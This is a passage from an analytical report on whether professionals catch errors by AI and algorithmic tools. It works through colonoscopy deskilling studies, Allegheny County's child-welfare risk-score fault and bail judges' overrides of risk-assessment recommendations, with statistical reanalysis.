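The last two rows are comparable because patients were assigned by date, so the same doctors worked in the same months. Detection was 3.0 points higher with AI (95% interval −1.5 to +7.5). But the evidence for a loss of skill comes from the first two rows, which are less comparable because patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper leaves it unclear whether all the later patients without AI came from the random assignment.

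### How certain the drop is

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.05 percentage points. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two rates and *n₁* and *n₂* as the numbers of examinations, the standard error of the difference is:

√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*] = √[0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648] = 0.0229

That is 2.29 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −10.5 to −1.6, which matches the published one.

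Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age and sex and for alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). Before the AI was introduced, adenomas were found in 226 examinations and not in the other 569, so the odds were 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, a detection rate of about 21.5%, so the adjustment makes the drop slightly larger.

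The simple standard error covers only the luck of which patients came. This is enough for a statement about these 19 doctors, but not for one about endoscopists in general, who may react to AI in different ways. If doctors' true changes have a standard deviation of τ points, and each of the 19 does the same share of the examinations, the standard error becomes:

√(2.29² + τ²/19)

| Spread of doctors' true changes (τ) | Standard error | 95% interval for the average change |
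|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.29 | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| 5 points | 2.56 | −11.1 to −1.0 |
| 10 points | 3.24 | −12.4 to +0.3 |
| 15 points | 4.13 | −14.2 to +2.0 |

The interval includes zero once τ exceeds about nine points. Adding patients would shrink only the first term under the root, and shrinking the second would require more doctors. The true intervals are somewhat wider than these because the doctors did very unequal numbers of examinations, with four doing fewer than ten in one of the two periods. The adjusted model includes a random effect for each endoscopist, but in its usual form this term allows only for different starting levels and treats the AI's effect as the same for everyone.

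There are signs that it did not. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists (95% interval −24.1 to −6.0) and by 2.9 points among the 14 men (−8.0 to +2.3). With so few women, one or two individuals could be responsible for much of this gap. The centres also differed:

| Centre | Before the AI | Afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
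| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Treating the four centres as the units of analysis gives an average change of −6.3 points (interval −14.2 to +1.6). The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

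### Other explanations for the drop

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. The biggest known change was Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients from the waiting list, and diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

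In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload and tiredness could have lowered detection. But the suspension took screening examinations off the doctors' schedules, so their total workload may have risen much less than these figures imply. The earlier examination count is also a little odd, because each centre supplied between 197 and 201 examinations. That looks more like a quota than a full count of three months' work, although the paper reports including all eligible patients. The study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, which would have shown whether anyone was rushing.

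A change in patient mix seems to me<br>

 a likelier cause than tiredness, because patients from the waiting list may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men (45.4% against 38.0%) and more patients under sedation, both of which should raise detection. Their regression supports this for men but not for sedation. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and older patients have far more adenomas.

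The adjustment for these differences was coarse. It grouped patients by age only as under 60 or 60 and over, and grouped reasons for the examination only as alarm symptoms or anything else. The reason was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection rates can vary widely with the reason. In a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those with symptoms.

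The results from AI days are also consistent with a change in patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their ability to find adenomas without AI, detection with AI should have been well above the old rate of 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Doctors searching less carefully on AI days as well would also explain it, and would be a direct failure of oversight.

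Budzyń and colleagues argue that skills had little time to change for other reasons because the periods they compared were short. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got out of the habit of looking for growths. This makes little difference to patients, because doctors miss the same growths either way, but a habit is probably easier to restore than a skill.

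Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, and asked for trials with careful attention to control conditions. One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, later told Lenharo for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

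Mori also worked on the Norwegian trial, which found no loss of skill. Its 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
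| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss of skill is compatible with both studies. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that any loss mainly concerned less serious growths. The Norwegian trial may have missed some of these.

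Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. Its less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Norwegian counts help estimate how much the change varies between doctors. Individual results ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 13, but most doctors did only about a hundred examinations per phase, and chance alone would produce nearly as much spread. Removing the chance component with a standard calculation gives a τ of about one point. With only 13 doctors, this estimate is very imprecise, and values up to about nine remain plausible. The Polish interval would then probably exclude zero, but only narrowly.

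*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covers a situation closer to the Polish one. A hospital in Yokohama installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, and the study compared 4,712 matched examinations. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Three years of practice could again have hidden some loss of skill, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI.

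*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), a letter about the Yokohama study, points out that doctors in that study found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI draws attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. If so, AI worsens oversight while it is on, even though doctors' unaided skill is intact. However, the hospital did not randomise patients, and cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI.

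### What a comparison group would have added

A large American study shows the value of a comparison group. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a trial in which veterans' hospitals were randomly selected to receive AI. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it, a difference-in-differences of 4.9 percentage points. The researchers had no record of whether the AI was on in each examination, so they could not test unaided skill. Dominitz told the newspaper that deskilling remains an open question.

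In Poland, the ideal comparison would have been similar centres that had no AI that winter but also lost their screening patients and drew on their waiting lists. If detection at those centres had fallen from 28% to 24%, something other than AI would have explained four of the six percentage points lost at the centres that had adopted AI. If it had stayed at 28%, patient mix, workload and season would have been much less convincing explanations. These centres would also have provided the doctors without exposure to AI who are needed to estimate Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

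A comparison group would have made the estimate fairer but less precise. If the comparison centres had contributed as many examinations as the four in the study, the standard error would have risen from 2.29 to about 3.24 points. Even if detection at the comparison centres had not changed, the confidence interval would have run from −12.4 to +0.3 points, before accounting for differences between doctors. A convincing study would therefore need many more centres and endoscopists, as well as a group without AI.

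## Child-welfare screeners who were shown wrong risk scores

A software fault at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County gave workers wrong risk scores for about two and a half years. Researchers later obtained scores recalculated from the right inputs. The hotline's records therefore come closer to showing which of the AI's outputs were wrong. The American radiology log and the Polish colonoscopy records don't show this.

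### The score, the flag and the fault

A hotline worker spends 25 to 35 minutes taking a call and writing it up, then recommends whether the county should investigate the family. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the studies cover only calls where the worker had a choice.

Since August 2016, workers have also seen a score from 1 to 20. In the version the studies cover, two statistical models produced it from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated the risk that the county would place a child outside the home, and the other estimated the risk of a further call about the child. The worker saw only the highest result across both models and all the children involved.

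If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software also flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still recommend against an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval. The software gave no recommendation for other calls, so workers could override it in the strict sense only on flagged calls.

In the live calculation, database queries often wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Workers did not know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records. The county fixed the fault in February 2019.

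De-Arteaga and colleagues published a first comparison of the shown and corrected scores in 2020. In a fuller version in 2022, they compared 12,680 calls from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from after its introduction up to December 2017. The later calls divide as follows.

| Score shown | Flag due and shown | Flag due but missing | No flag due, none shown | Flag shown by mistake | Total |
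|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 333 | 1,682 | 3,820 | 1 | 5,836 |
| Correct | 498 | 223 | 1,730 | 7 | 2,458 |
| Too high | 60 | 53 | 2,506 | 33 | 2,652 |
| Total | 891 | 1,958 | 8,056 | 41 | 10,946 |

The score was wrong in 78% of calls, though usually by only a few points. The errors had a larger effect on the flag, which was missing from 69% of the calls that should have had one. A flag could be missing even when the score was correct, because the flag depended only on the placement model, while the score could come from the other model.

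Some mismatches arose because the records changed between the call and the recalculation, not because of the fault. For example, the county sometimes identified a different adult as the perpetrator.

### Why an accidental fault makes a good test

An AI's ordinary mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases, where professionals are also more likely to go wrong. If professionals catch few of these mistakes, the reason may be that the cases are hard rather than that they checked carelessly. A failed database query has nothing to do with the worker, and if it affects calls at random, the calls with wrong scores are on average no harder than the rest. Deliberately planted errors have the same advantage.

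Suppose two groups of calls have the same corrected score, but the fault lowered the displayed score in one of them. Workers who follow the display will investigate calls in that group less often, while workers who rely on their own reading of the case will investigate both groups equally often. If the fault is random, the difference in investigation rates measures how far the wrong score influenced decisions.

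A worker who never looks at the score would do perfectly on this test, so interpreting the result requires evidence that workers used the score at all.

### Whether workers used the score

After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 77% of the calls that qualified for a flag, up from 65%. For all other calls, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. As a placebo test, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, both before the tool was introduced, and found similar rates at every score. A gradual trend is therefore unlikely to explain the changes.

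But the flag alone can't explain the rise, because workers investigated calls that warranted a flag at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that most of these calls still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to families' histories in general.

A different technical accident gives a cleaner estimate of how much such scores influence decisions. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States whose software could display a risk score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. They applied difference-in-differences to about 130,000 observations. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families but had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and its effect shrank over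 time. The study includes no wrong scores, so it doesn't directly test whether screeners catch errors. But if scores influence decisions this little, many errors will do no harm even if nobody notices them.

### Scores that were too low

In the 2020 analysis, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher. They investigated about 30% of the other calls in that range. Their decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones, even though they never saw the corrected scores.

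The fuller version uses a logistic regression to compare calls with the same corrected score, accounting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were 1.70 times as high as for a correctly scored call (95% interval 1.52 to 1.90). This would raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%. When the flag was also missing, the odds were 1.36 times as high.

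This result is strange because a score that is too low should make an investigation less likely or, if workers ignore it, make no difference. The affected calls must have differed from the others in some way that the corrected score does not capture, as De-Arteaga and colleagues say. They found that investigations of these calls led to county services, or to the reopening of an old case, much more often than investigations of correctly scored calls (odds ratio 2.76), which suggests that the families were at higher risk.

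The fault replaced counts with zero, which changed nothing for families whose count was already zero. It therefore mostly affected families with something on record, which a worker who opened the file would see. This may have made the errors easier to catch.

### Scores that were too high

Among calls with the same corrected score, a displayed score that was too high raised the odds of an investigation by a factor of 1.19 (1.07 to 1.32), which is consistent with the wrong score having a small influence. But investigations of these calls led to services or a reopened case at least as often as investigations of correctly scored calls, so the extra investigations may have been justified.

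Flags shown by mistake are the closest thing in the data to a wrong recommendation. In the 2020 analysis, workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In this report's terms, the catch rate was 43% and the false-override rate about 34%. The nine-point gap suggests that workers had at best a weak ability to tell wrong flags from right ones. The fuller version has 41 calls flagged by mistake. If the 2020 analysis had a similar number, the 95% interval around the 57% would run from about 42% to 72%, so there may have been no gap.

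In the fuller version's regression, a mistaken flag, together with the inflated score that usually came with it, multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01). The investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, which is a fair reading given that the result is based on 41 calls.

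Workers had good reasons to treat the two directions differently. They could investigate a low-scoring family on their own, but needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call. Hotline workers also fear missing a child in danger more than any other mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found a different pattern among judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but became more lenient when those for violent offences were too mild.

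### Which families the fault affected

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the fault was random by training two models to predict the size of each error from the other data on the call. Both did substantially better than guessing, so the errors depended partly on the family.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that the displayed scores were too high more often for white children than for Black children. At the same displayed score, workers investigated calls about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often. Accounting for whether each score was too high or too low reduced this apparent bias to 0.2 points. The fault can't be the whole explanation, because there was also a gap of 5.5 points after it was repaired. That gap disappeared only when the analysis also accounted for the allegations and other features of the call.

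A baseline from before the tool's introduction would solve much of this problem. If researchers could run the faulty software on calls from 2015, they would know which ones it would have scored too low. Workers in 2015 saw no score. If they had investigated these calls 13 points more often than others with the same corrected score, a 13-point gap after the introduction would mean that the wrong scores had no influence. A five-point gap would mean that the wrong scores had prevented some investigations. Neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the fault, so this comparison is impossible. Organisations that discover a fault could make such studies much easier by saving a copy of the broken software before they repair it.

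In Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates for Black and white children, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the investigation rate of about 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 percentage points after the repair. Workers may have come to rely more on the score once it made sense. Or they may have judged calls exactly as before, and the repaired score agreed better with what they saw in the records. Everyone got the repaired score at once, so there is no comparison group to separate these explanations.

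### Whether experience helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers might have coped well with the wrong scores because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 76 workers. Eleven were senior, having handled at least 300 calls before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen were junior, having handled at least 300 calls, all after it arrived. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

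Junior workers' decisions followed the displayed score slightly more closely than senior workers' did (1.1 percentage points per point of score, compared with 0.8). Junior workers also investigated about six percentage points less often at a typical score of 13. Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for many features of the calls, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of this difference.

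All three groups responded to the errors in nearly the same way. Among calls without a flag, a displayed score that was too low went with a higher investigation rate than a correct score of the same size:

| Workers | Increase in investigation rate |
|---|---|
| Senior | 13.8 points |
| Junior | 14.8 points |
| Temporary and others | 14.0 points |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.91). Workers apparently didn't need experience without the tool to notice its errors, which is encouraging for workplaces where new staff have never worked without AI. But if the affected families had conspicuous histories, any worker who read the file would have investigated them more often. A test with subtler errors might still have shown a difference.

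Cheng and Chouldechova found that when scores were too high, the investigation rate across all workers was only 3.7 percentage points lower than for correct scores of the same size. They call such errors "sticky". An inflated score may be harder to notice, since a worker would have to conclude that something is missing from the family's file. Scores that were too high may also have been off by less than scores that were too low, but the analysis did not separate errors by size.

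### What the corrected score leaves out

A corrected score is the model's intended output, but it can still be wrong about a child, so a worker who matches it may be wrong too. The model doesn't use what the caller says, and a worker who departs from the corrected score because of something the caller said may well be right. The model also predicts official decisions rather than harm. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

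The fault therefore shows how far workers' decisions held steady when the displayed score differed from the one the model should have given, which is a narrower question than whether they protected children. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the results of investigations as a second check. One advantage of this check is that the social workers who investigate are not allowed to know the score, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). However, results exist only for families that the county investigated, and they depend on judgements by the same agency. An investigator may also be more willing to offer services to a family with a long record, regardless of the current danger.

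Hospital records are a more independent measure of harm to children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial of a similar tool and found that harm fell when workers had access to the tool. Linking Allegheny County's hospital records to its two sets of scores could show whether children came to harm after a falsely low score led a worker to screen out the call, though such cases might be too rare for a firm answer.

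### Reasons that click records omit

None of these data show what workers thought of a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The county recorded 52 meetings soon after it introduced a risk score, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could see the score, and these teams were supposed to form an initial view before looking at it.

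When the score agreed with their view, the caseworkers said so and never questioned it. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score contradicted them, they usually explained the difference away.

Some of their explanations were good reasons to override the score. The score did not include the current report, so a child with a fresh injury could get a 1 if the family had no history. In one case, the team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Caseworkers also knew which families were already getting help and whether the person making the report was in the middle of a bitter divorce. A click log would show only the score and whether there was an investigation, not these reasons.

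Other explanations were based on mistakes. Caseworkers often assumed a parent's criminal record had pushed a score up, but this tool did not use criminal records. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. An override can be correct even if the reason for it is wrong, but a team that misunderstands how the score works will find it harder to recognise a faulty score.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, the team was about to drop a report of physical abuse when a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that the unexplained cuts deserved a closer look. In the other, a score of 20 prompted the team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the family.

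They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The statistic is weak evidence for that, because decisions can agree with a score nobody has seen, as they did in Allegheny County before the county adopted the tool. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that reaches about +0.06 in log-odds per point of score, close to the 0.064 that De-Arteaga and colleagues estimated for the corrected score in Allegheny County. The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

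The habit of explaining scores away may be part of the reason the fault in Allegheny County lasted so long. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises interviews in which screeners there knew little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of figuring it out. Caseworkers in Douglas County played a similar game. In one round, a caseworker guessed that the score was 8, learned that it was 15, and stuck with 8. People who expect odd scores can make sound decisions about individual families without ever suspecting a fault that should be reported.

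## Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail court records have the same gap as Allegheny County's, which had investigation results only for families that the county investigated. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and often sees an algorithm's risk score and recommendation first. The records show pretrial misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) only for defendants the judge released, so they can't show what detained defendants would have done at home.

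The outcome of a judge's override can be observed only when the judge releases someone the algorithm advised detaining. If the judge detains someone it advised releasing, neither the judge nor a researcher can find out what that person would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, a name that goes back to *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

### What the records leave open

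Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 1,000 defendants. Judges override it and release 300 of them, of whom 90 reoffend or miss court. The misconduct rate among those released is 30%, but the rate for all 1,000 depends on what the 700 in jail would have done if released. If none of them would have reoffended or missed court, the rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. If all of them would have, it is (90 + 700)/1,000, or 79%.

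The catch rate is just as uncertain, because the log is consistent with both excellent oversight and oversight much worse than chance. A recommendation to detain counts as wrong if the defendant would stay out of trouble when released. The judges overrode 210 wrong recommendations. If all 700 detained defendants would have offended, there were no other wrong recommendations, so the catch rate is 100% and the false-override rate is 90/790, or 11%. If none of the 700 would have offended, there were 910 wrong recommendations, and the judges overrode 23% of them and all 90 of the correct ones.

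A study of overrides can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age and criminal record, because a judge may have detained someone for a good reason that the data don't include. Whether judges have such reasons is part of what the study is trying to find out. As Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) explain in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the assumption requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is visible is unrelated to what it would be. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from cases that experts decide consistently, if there is reason to think their consistency reflects expertise. This is also circular when researchers are trying to measure the experts' skill. All such methods depend on assumptions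 that nobody can verify, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out.

### How strict and lenient judges narrow the range

Courts often assign cases by rota, which gives researchers a better option. Suppose the judges in the example were strict, and the rota sent another 1,000 comparable defendants to lenient judges, who released 800. Of those released, 304 (38%) offended. The misconduct rate for all 1,000 is between 30.4%, if none of the 200 detained defendants would have offended on release, and 50.4%, if all of them would have.

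Because the two groups are comparable, they should have the same underlying rate, apart from chance. That rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 30.4% and 50.4%. This narrows the uncertainty from 70 percentage points to 20 without any assumption about how judges choose whom to release.

The misconduct rate rose from 30% to 38% as the release rate rose from 30% to 80%, or 0.16 points for each extra point of release. If this linear trend continues to full release, the misconduct rate for everyone would be 38 + 20 × 0.16, or 41.2%. In each group of 1,000, about 412 recommendations would then be correct and 588 would be wrong.

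| | Strict judges | Lenient judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (catch rate) | 210 of 588 (36%) | 496 of 588 (84%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected (false-override rate) | 90 of 412 (22%) | 304 of 412 (74%) |

The lenient judges caught far more errors, but mainly because they overrode far more recommendations of every kind.

This calculation fails if the caseloads differ, or if the judge affects how defendants behave after release, say by ordering treatment for addiction. The line must also be accurate where there are no data. If the lenient judges had been better at choosing whom to release, perhaps only 36% of the defendants they released would have offended. The line would then have reached 38.4%, although the defendants were the same.

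Judges differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges deciding whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable is also the most accurate, holding 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful ones liable. The judge who finds the fewest liable does so for 55% of negligent people and 45% of careful ones. This example violates an assumption of many studies that use judge assignment, which is that a stricter judge is stricter with everyone on average. The extrapolation can still work when judges differ in skill, but only if skill doesn't vary with leniency in a way that makes the line curve.

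Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate average misconduct risk by race. They needed these estimates to compare how judges treated white and Black defendants who posed the same risk. The approach can also measure the value of judges' overrides.

### The bail study

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The data cover 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and prior arrests, and gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of a missed hearing. A new-arrest score of 6 triggers a recommendation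 to detain.

Judges generally decide before the hearing, based on a report that contains the scores, the charges and notes by a pretrial officer. The hearing is held by video link and usually lasts under five minutes. The report therefore includes most of what the judge knew, which is unusual for a study of professional judgement.

| | Algorithm recommended detention | Algorithm recommended release |
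|---|---|---|
| Released | 3,142 | 28,208 |
| Detained | 2,721 | 3,784 |
| Misconduct among those released | 29% | 14% |
| Possible misconduct rate for the whole group | 16–62% | 12–24% |

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. More than half of the overrides kept someone in jail, so no one can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released.

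The table counts defendants as released only if they left jail, which could depend on money. Of those released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had paid bail. A defendant who couldn't pay counts as detained, even if the judge expected payment. Angelova and colleagues treat a high bail as effectively a decision to detain. That is reasonable in many cases, but some of the "overrides" may depend more on what the defendant could afford than on what the judge intended.

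The judges did pay attention to the algorithm. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied another natural experiment, where only some cases came with a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for judges, perhaps by reducing the blame they face if a released defendant reoffends. Agreement with the algorithm may therefore have little to do with whether the judge found its assessment convincing.

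### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

A judge may override the algorithm because of a general preference for releasing more or fewer people, or because of a different view of who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test the judge's ability to spot errors. Angelova and colleagues isolate this ability by holding the release rate fixed. They compare a judge who releases 84.5% of defendants with a hypothetical rule that releases the 84.5% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge differed from the algorithm only in how many people to release, the defendants released by the judge and by the rule would have the same misconduct rate.

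The rule would release some people whom judges detained, so its misconduct rate has to be extrapolated. The researchers take the defendants whose scores are low enough for release under the rule and plot their misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. If 17% of the defendants the judge released committed misconduct, the judge's discretion added 3.2 points to the rate. The researchers repeat this at nine score cutoffs and get rates from 11.5%, for a rule that releases the lowest-scoring 69% of defendants, to 14.7%, for releasing everyone.

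The court runs day and night with rotating judges. Different judges tend to cover nights and weekends, so assignment is close to random only within a shift, and the analysis adjusts for shift and time. After this adjustment, the judges' leniency was not significantly related to the recorded features of their cases (p = 0.28). The evidence for random assignment was weaker among defendants recommended for detention (p = 0.06), where homeless people, for example, tended to get slightly stricter judges. But the differences in leniency were about half a percentage point or less.

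The extrapolation was also fairly small, because some judges released over 95% of all their defendants. At the lower score cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everyone.

### Nine in ten judges did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had higher rates of defendant misconduct than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, and 10% had lower rates. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

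Quasi-random assignment greatly narrows the possible range for the share of judges who underperform. With only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share could be from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and applied best-case and worst-case assumptions to the remaining defendants, the share was between 87% and 90%.

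In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Correcting for chance raises the figure to 90%. The average judge is 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, and chance scatters the estimates around that average, so some judges who are worse than the algorithm appear to be better. The correction assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, but a method without this assumption gives a similar figure, 92%.

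The comparison with random release is much shakier, as alternative versions of the analysis make clear.

| Version | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed hearings only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
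| Defendants without a felony charge | 81% | 80% |

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether judges detained riskier people than they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% offended, and the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. Together these figures imply a rate of (14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9)/0.17, or about 9%, for the detained defendants, which would make them much safer on average than those released. But the standard error of 1.0 percentage point on the 14.7% becomes about six points for the detained group, so their rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Judges may well have detained slightly riskier people than they released, though the algorithm would still have identified risky defendants better.

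The study cannot reliably identify the best 10% of judges, although differences between judges do seem to last. When each judge's cases were split into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point further above the algorithm's in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points further above it in the later half (standard error 0.27). But a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would often pick the wrong ones. Override rates, years of experience and law degrees wouldn't help it choose, because none had a significant relationship with performance. Former police officers did worse on average.

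### What the better judges did differently

To study behaviour, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" ones. The "high-skill" label slightly overstates that group's skill, since it includes every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of underperforming the algorithm. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

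High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations about equally often and released similar shares of defendants at each risk score. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

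Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from private information, or facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. For example, the low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which the researchers say was a weak predictor of misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

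This explanation is plausible, but the imitation test can't separate useful information from luck. The researchers sorted judges by their results in the same cases they used for the test, so lucky judges were more likely both to be placed in the high-skill group and to beat their imitation. Sorting the judges on their earlier cases and running the test on later ones would largely solve this.

The better judges may also have changed what happened after release. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the low-skill judges relied more on monetary bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a low misconduct rate partly reflects the conditions a judge set rather than how well the judge predicted misconduct. Setting effective conditions is valuable, but it is different from detecting errors in the algorithm's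 output. Such an effect would also weaken the extrapolation, which assumes that a defendant's chance of offending doesn't depend on who ordered the release.

### Overreaction to a violent case

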